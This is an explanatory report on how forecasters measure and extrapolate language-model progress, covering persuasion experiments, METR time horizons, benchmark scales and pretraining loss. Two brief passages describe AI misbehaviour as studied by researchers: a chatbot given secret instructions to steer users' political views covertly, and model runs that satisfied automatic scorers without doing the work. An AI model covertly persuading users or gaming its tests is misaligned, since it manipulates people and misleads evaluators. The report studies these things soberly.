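# Forecasting the social effects of rapid improvement in large language models

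## What is being forecast, and the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. By most measures the models have improved quickly and fairly steadily since 2019, and forecasters use that record to predict how they will affect politics, work and security. The forecasts differ a great deal. Some of the difference comes from disagreement about the technology, but much of it arises because forecasters use the same term for different things.

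### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call these strengths weights. The developer shows the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets one wrong. The network learns the rules of grammar and the capital of France this way, without a programmer writing them in.

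Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of each passage in an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Doing that well takes a good deal of knowledge about whatever the passage describes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model can continue a text fluently but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

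The second stage, post-training, relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, which are scored, and training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer that scored well. People can score answers by saying which they prefer, and for mathematics and programming a computer can score them by checking the result or running the code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models work through a problem at length before they answer, rather than from size alone. Arithmetic is easy to grade automatically and political argument is hard, which is one reason to be careful about inferring progress in political argument from progress in arithmetic.

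Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The well-known MMLU benchmark has exam questions at roughly undergraduate level in subjects from chemistry to law, and by late 2025 the leading models answered more than 90% correctly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored above 80%. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, so most of the long trend lines in AI forecasting use benchmark scores.

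Benchmarks measure capability, meaning what a model can do when tested under good conditions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which models often do better on tests than in practice, partly because the tests cover a narrow range of tasks and partly because the questions sometimes leak into the training text. A benchmark score is therefore an indirect measure of a model's usefulness, and an even less direct measure of its social effects.

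### Capability, use and social effect

People tend to mix three questions in public argument: what models will be able to do, how widely people and organisations will use them, and what will change in society as a result. For the third question, a social effect is a measurable change in what people believe, do, earn or are allowed to say.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, similarly distinguishes three stages: when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built the model; when it enters widely used products; and when productivity, jobs or security measurably change. In the review's example, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

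The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since software spreads almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Their warning is fair, but it applies mostly to the gap between capability and use. The slow part of electrification came after adoption had begun, and rapid user growth is weak evidence that this stage will go faster for AI.

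The wording of a question also affects the forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Some recent surveys deliberately separate forecasts of capabilities, adoption and impact. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts of all three from 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030. This is a forecast of adoption, and it leaves open whether AI will change how much those workers produce or earn.

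A model may be able to write persuasive messages without changing public opinion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with 10,417 participants and found that a conversation with a chatbot moved opinions about as much as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. But a voter has to receive a message before it can persuade them. The experiments ensured that participants did, while real campaigns must find people willing to talk politics with a chatbot. The researchers estimated that chatbots might persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 by the usual methods, but still judged the usual methods much easier to scale up.

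Less than a year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reached a different answer about capability. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, they tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Over eight weeks, this chatbot changed opinion about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. Four in ten of the people given the chatbot never encountered the argument, and the rest mostly encountered it in passing. These results don't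 show that the social effect is zero, and Velez and colleagues note that even small shifts could matter in a close election. But no one could have predicted the size of the effect from the model's persuasiveness.

### How forecasters state what they expect

The simplest summary of a group's forecasts is the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate prediction). The economists' median forecast for US economic growth over 2025–2029 was 2.5% a year.

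A median doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is, so good surveys also ask for percentiles. A forecaster who puts the 10th percentile at 1.2% and the 90th at 5.5% gives a 10% chance that growth will fall below 1.2% and a 10% chance that it will exceed 5.5%. The range between them is an 80% credible interval. These figures are the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles for a world of very rapid AI progress, so they describe a typical economist's uncertainty, not the spread of opinion across the profession. When Karger and colleagues pooled every economist's full distribution, the upper end of the range rose to about 6.4%. A pooled range includes disagreement between forecasters as well as each forecaster's own uncertainty, and reports of expert forecasts do not always make clear which kind of range they give.

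A confidence interval looks similar, but it describes how much a measurement, such as the result of an experiment, could vary depending on who happened to be sampled. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the openly persuasive conversation raised support for the side being argued by 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 16.9 to 24.9. That interval, like any confidence interval, covers only sampling error. It leaves out the separate and probably larger uncertainty about whether people who are paid to chat in a survey behave like voters at home.

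Forecasts can also be conditional, estimating how likely or how large B will be if A happens. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked for economic forecasts under each. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year under that scenario and 2.5% with no condition. Conditional forecasts can also show where people disagree, because two people who give different forecasts for the same scenario must disagree about its consequences. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would arrive. The sample was small and most of the economists invited did not take part, but the result suggests that a better forecast of capability would not be enough to settle the argument.

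It is easy to lose the condition when repeating such a forecast. In spring 2026 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a tolerable cost. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of its happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. "Experts expect it in 2050" is therefore wrong. The chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the even-odds date lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Only roughly, because multiplying the medians of two separate questions is not quite legitimate.)

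Conditional questions can tie a test result directly to a social outcome. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot that asked 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical evaluation results. If the condition never comes about, nobody can check the forecast, so most forecasts about a scenario with a 14% chance of occurring will probably go unscored. A conditional forecast is also not a claim about cause. Worlds with rapid AI progress are likely to differ from others in other ways, such as how much companies invest, and some of the predicted difference may come from those. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which compared harms across progress scenarios, says only that its method can be used to "partially identify" the added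 risk.

### Scoring a probability

One outcome rarely proves a probability forecast right or wrong. If a forecaster says 70% and the event fails to happen, well, that should occur three times in ten. Over many questions, though, a record builds up, and the usual way to grade it is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference:

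- Forecast 70%, the event happens: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- Forecast 70%, the event does not happen: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 without knowing anything, so a score above 0.25 is a bad sign.

Squaring the error gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is lower than any other report would give. Exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30, and hedging at 50% gives 0.25.

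The score works poorly for rare events. If one person puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, they disagree by a factor of ten, yet in a year without the disaster their scores differ by only about 0.0001. It takes a very large number of questions to show which of them forecasts better, and many of the most alarming forecasts about AI concern events that have never happened.

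### Measuring a change of opinion

Experiments on persuasion measure an attitude shift, the average change in stated opinion that a message or conversation causes. The shift is often reported in percentage points. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 10% of its starting level, which makes the same change look larger. Percentage points suit yes-or-no questions and are easy to picture as votes.

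Many surveys ask people how strongly they agree, on a scale from one to five. The natural unit for measuring shifts in these answers is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Dividing a shift by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to a point ahead of about 64% of it. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move the same person ahead of about 51%.

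Velez and colleagues give their main results in both units and in raw points on the scale:

| | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 |

The columns cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. The first two come from an average of three questions, while the last comes from a single question about a payment of $1,500 a month, with neutral answers counted as opposition. The last column therefore counts a person who moves from "neutral" to "agree" as a new supporter but does not register a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". The gain in support depends on how many people started near the line between "neutral" and "agree". In the first of the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot moved opinion on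 immigration by 0.36 scale points, about three quarters of the 0.49 in the table, but the gain on their main question was only about 13 percentage points.

Readers can also easily mistake scale points for percentages of people. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, an article from an American think tank, describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters an average of 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale. This doesn't mean that 3.9% of them changed their vote. The average would be the same if every voter moved 3.9 points or if one in ten moved 39 points and the rest didn't move.

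## How fast language models have improved since 2019

In 2020 the best language model on the MMLU exam questions was GPT-3, which scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The small gain after 2023 understates how much models improved, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

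Researchers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the old and new scores aren't directly comparable. The percentages alone don't show whether going from 10% to 40% on a new exam is a bigger step than going from 40% to 85% on the old one. To follow seven years of progress, researchers need a scale that covers the whole period. They have tried measuring how long tasks take people, putting many benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty, and measuring how accurately a model predicts text.

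### Human working time as a scale

The best-known of these scales is the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and it explains the method and updates the results on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

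To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. A short task might be a question about the syntax of a programming language, which takes a few seconds. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. Each task has a definition of success that a computer can check. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, METR uses an expert's estimate.

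Next the model attempts every task six times, with software tools to work with, and staff look for runs that satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the work. Models mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the decline:

log [p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the task's length for a human and p is the model's chance of success, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The fitting procedure finds the α and β that best match each model's results. Every doubling of t takes β off the logarithm of the odds. At the 50% horizon the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Solving for t gives the two points that METR reports:

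- 50% horizon: t = 2^(α / β)
- 80% horizon: t = 2^((α − 1.39) / β)

If each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success, a model with even odds on a two-hour task has odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task and 4 to 1 on a half-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A real model's success rate can fall much more slowly as tasks get longer, which widens the gap between the two horizons. The first published estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, were about 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

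The 80% figure deserves less trust than it usually gets. With only two parameters, the curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, and METR (2026) warns in a note on limitations that a model can improve on very long tasks and have its 80% horizon go down as a result. (Success on the long tasks flattens the curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 80% line earlier.)

The 50% figure describes a task's difficulty, measured by how long the task takes people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster. Their success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelance contractors.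 An employee who already knows the code would often be quicker.

### From two seconds to twelve hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
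| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The horizon grew about 21,600-fold from the top of the table to the bottom. That is a little over 14 doublings in seven years, or about one every six months. METR estimates the doubling time from all the leading models, not just the first and last. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, fits a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

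The result depends on where the line begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and compared the doubling times before and after:

| Models included | Original suite | Revised suite | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 130.8 days | 7-fold |
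| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR did not rerun the oldest models and used their original estimates in both. In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth, although the models themselves had not changed. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 95% interval for the revised post-2023 figure runs from 107 to 161 days, so the two estimates are statistically compatible, but the interval is too wide to justify the decimal in "130.8 days".

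*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The same article gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart. That is close to the rate since 2023, while the original headline figure, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months.

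### Why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain

METR published its 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours.

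The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, and at the post-2023 growth rate the leading models take nearly 16 months to improve by that much. The measurement therefore established that the model was very capable, but not whether it was ahead of the trend.

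METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails some of its tasks, and by early 2026 few such tasks were left. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the original estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, and the other lengths were estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

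Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee points out that many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take part.

Time horizons also have a conceptual problem that more money won't fix. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. Cotra suspects that many very long projects can be at least partly divided in the same way. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, but a month of work on a shopping website is fairly easy to split. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size, and its time horizon would no longer be a very useful measure. Cotra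 doubts that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead.

### What reanalysis changed

METR publishes its data, and two reanalyses in autumn 2026 tested different assumptions.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, replaced log₂ t in the formula, where t is the human time, with a spline, a flexible curve. They fitted it to the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, using the same shape for all the models. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Going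 from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new version also predicted results better on tasks held back from the fitting, under several scoring rules of the same family as the Brier score.

This matters for the period when the trend seemed to speed up. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that tenfold rise lay inside the flat stretch, so it probably took less real improvement than the chart suggests. The overall growth is still exponential. The horizons are estimated without release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge the trend.

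The other reanalysis concerned the human times, which METR treats as exact and calculates without failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, let the human times vary and recomputed the results. Including failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A person who gives up after five hours would have needed more than five, so leaving such people out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

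If every horizon is too low by the same factor, correcting the error raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error amounts to only 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about two years at the long-run rate. An error that grows with task length would also make the doubling time wrong. This would happen if METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its best programmers, because the long tasks would then look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for more.

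Both checks accept METR's tasks as they are, but much of the criticism is about the tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different absolute levels, and many readers took that as independent confirmation. A critic writing in Transformer disagrees, arguing that many of these tests also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies aggressively tune their models for all of them. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further and argues from the AI companies' internal records that horizons on real research work are far shorter. The past data are also little help in predicting what comes next. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows four curves that fit the past equally well but diverge sharply afterwards.

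### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Measuring the time horizon requires a specially built set of tasks, but item response theory, a branch of statistics that developed around school and aptitude testing, can use existing benchmarks. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on the same scale. Two pupils who sat different exams can be compared if other pupils sat both, because the other pupils' results show how much harder one exam was.

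Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with language models in place of pupils and whole benchmarks in place of questions. The researchers, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

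The equation fixes only differences, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, which looks like a modest gain. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.6 and an α of 3, they would score about 5% and 54%. Both pairs of scores describe the same difference in capability. The method handles saturation by using easy benchmarks to separate the old models and hard ones to separate the new models, with models tested on both linking the two groups.

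The equation contains no dates, yet the capability of the leading models rose in a fairly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended the line three years from October 2025, which they call a naive extrapolation, and got a score of around 4.4 by October 2028.

To make its capability scores easier to interpret, the paper compares them with METR's time horizons. The scores predict the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. Linear growth in capability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The paper converts the 2028 score into tasks of about 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. It gives the corresponding doubling time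 as about five months in the text and about four in a footnote, and the published formula gives 4.1. For a score of 4.4, the same formula gives roughly 1,900 hours of work, which is 48 working weeks or 11 weeks around the clock, and neither matches the paper's 17 weeks. Small changes in the inputs change the result a lot that far out, so the projection can't be much more precise than "months of human work".

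The researchers acknowledge that describing each model with one number is a simplification. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

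Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of the scale, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic keeps its own index, AECI, which has provided some of the strongest evidence that progress has sped up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the company's records and estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained much of the speedup but had no decisive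 evidence.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the public chart several ways and found that the points also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one. A jump from a new model size might not happen again soon, whereas the gains from a steeper slope would keep adding up. Results from a few more models should show which description is better.

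### Predicting text

A model's pretraining loss is how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before, measured at the end of the first stage of training. For each small piece of the text, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next piece, given everything before it)

If a model gave every correct piece a probability of one in four, its loss would be 1.39. At one in three, the loss would be 1.10. A loss of zero would require perfect prediction, which is impossible because text is never fully predictable. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 and 3 in these examples. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

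Loss doesn't hit a ceiling as MMLU scores did, and nobody has to write new questions to measure it. AI companies used to keep it secret because it reveals how well their training methods work. That changed in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to hold development at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He conceded in the announcement that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed that (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

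*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss, which falls as models improve, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data and only a few releases. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own computer code, so it is a good guide to progress in programming but less clearly a guide to progress in other uses, such as political conversation.

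Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees problems with using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, developers can also shift the loss by changing how they organise training or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

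The evidence that loss misses something important is in OpenAI's own models. The table sets their loss beside Anthropic's capability index and the scale that Ho and colleagues built, with o1 and o3 at their high-effort settings on the latter:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
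| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but they are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The difference is even greater on METR's scale, where GPT-4o has a time horizon of about 5 minutes and o3 has one of two hours. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but comes third on both indexes. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, a smaller gain.

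Someone watching only the loss would therefore have missed most of the improvement in 2024 and 2025. Someone watching only the index could also miss progress, because a model with a much lower loss but no better index score may be a stronger base for reinforcement learning that the company has not yet done.

### Where the measures agree

All of these measures support the claim that models kept improving up to late 2026, with no sign of a slowdown. Horizons were still growing exponentially in METR's November update. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's disclosure, reports that the company's newest internal model, also from November, had a markedly better index score and a much lower loss than its best public model.

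The recent rate is also higher than the earlier one on every measure, but the measures agree less closely here. The time horizon grew about 2.2 times as fast from 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. Improvement on Anthropic's index sped up by a factor of 1.9 starting in October 2025, and improvement in OpenAI's loss sped up by a factor of seven starting in February 2026. Each apparent acceleration might only reflect a change in the tasks, a single jump in model size, or a short run of data. It would be odd for all of those explanations to be right at once, so some acceleration is likely, but no single multiplier fits all the measures.

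Statements such as "AI doubles in ability every four months" are also true only for the unit in which ability is measured. Over the years that Ho and colleagues studied, the same progress was exponential in hours of human work and linear in capability units, while OpenAI's loss fell so slowly that a reader could have mistaken it for stagnation.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

The time horizon and most of the benchmarks behind the indexes rely on answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on these problems, so the tests are concentrated where training has helped most. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

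The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. These results cover only late 2026, so judgement could be improving as fast as programming from a lower base, or much more slowly.

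Reliability also matters more for work that can't be tested automatically. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 long software tasks at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. A programmer with a good automatic test can still find an unreliable model very useful, because they can run it again until the code passes. Someone who asks for a research plan or a reading of an argument has no such test, so they have to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one themselves.

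## How a trend in test scores is extended into the future

GPT-4 surprised many people with its skill at programming and writing when it came out in 2023. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt blamed the way people usually forecast, which is to look at the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. In a fast-moving field, those improvements are usually too small. Steinhardt called this method a zeroth-order forecast and recommended a first-order one, in which forecasters measure how fast systems have been improving, extend that rate, and then consider why it might rise or fall.

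The terms "zeroth-order" and "first-order" come from calculus. A zeroth-order approximation uses only the current value of a quantity, and a first-order approximation adds its slope. A second-order approximation would add curvature, which is how the slope itself changes. Much of the argument among forecasters in late 2026 is about whether the slope is changing.

Steinhardt used the first-order method to describe GPT2030, an imaginary language model of the year 2030. One projection was of how much work its owner could get from it. Training GPT-3 took enough computation to run the finished model about 900 billion times, and each run produces a word or part of a word. At a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, one person would need about 3,400 years to produce that much text. Steinhardt extended the growth of training data to 2030, allowing for a shortage of new text, and got 1.8 million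 years of work. Running at five times human speed, 1.8 million copies of the model would finish that work in 2.4 months.

The ranges were wide, from 0.4 million to 10 million years of work, at half to 20 times human speed. Steinhardt also expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, based partly on extending benchmark scores and partly on judgement. Someone making a first-order forecast can therefore be very uncertain, but is unlikely to conclude that a model seven years away will be "GPT-4 but a bit better".

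### Extending an exponential

When a quantity has no upper limit, as with the time horizon, forecasters usually fit an exponential curve:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t / d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. The value of d comes from METR's fits to release dates and measured horizons.

The table starts from an assumed 50% time horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and projects it twelve months ahead at three growth rates. The fastest is tenfold growth a year, the pace since 2024 according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026.

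| Doubling time | Period behind the estimate | Doublings in 12 months | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019–2025 (METR's original headline) | 1.7 | 16 hours |
| 4.3 months | since 2023 | 2.8 | 34 hours |
| 3.6 months | since 2024 | 3.3 | 49 hours |

The slowest rate gives two working days and the fastest gives more than a working week. The three estimates come from different versions of METR's task suite, so a small part of the difference between them comes from the tasks rather than the period. METR (2026) also calculated a doubling time for each period using only the revised suite from January 2026, which removes that problem. With these doubling times, changing only the starting year of the fitted line raises the projection almost fivefold, from 18 hours for 2019 to 34 hours for 2023 and 85 hours for 2024.

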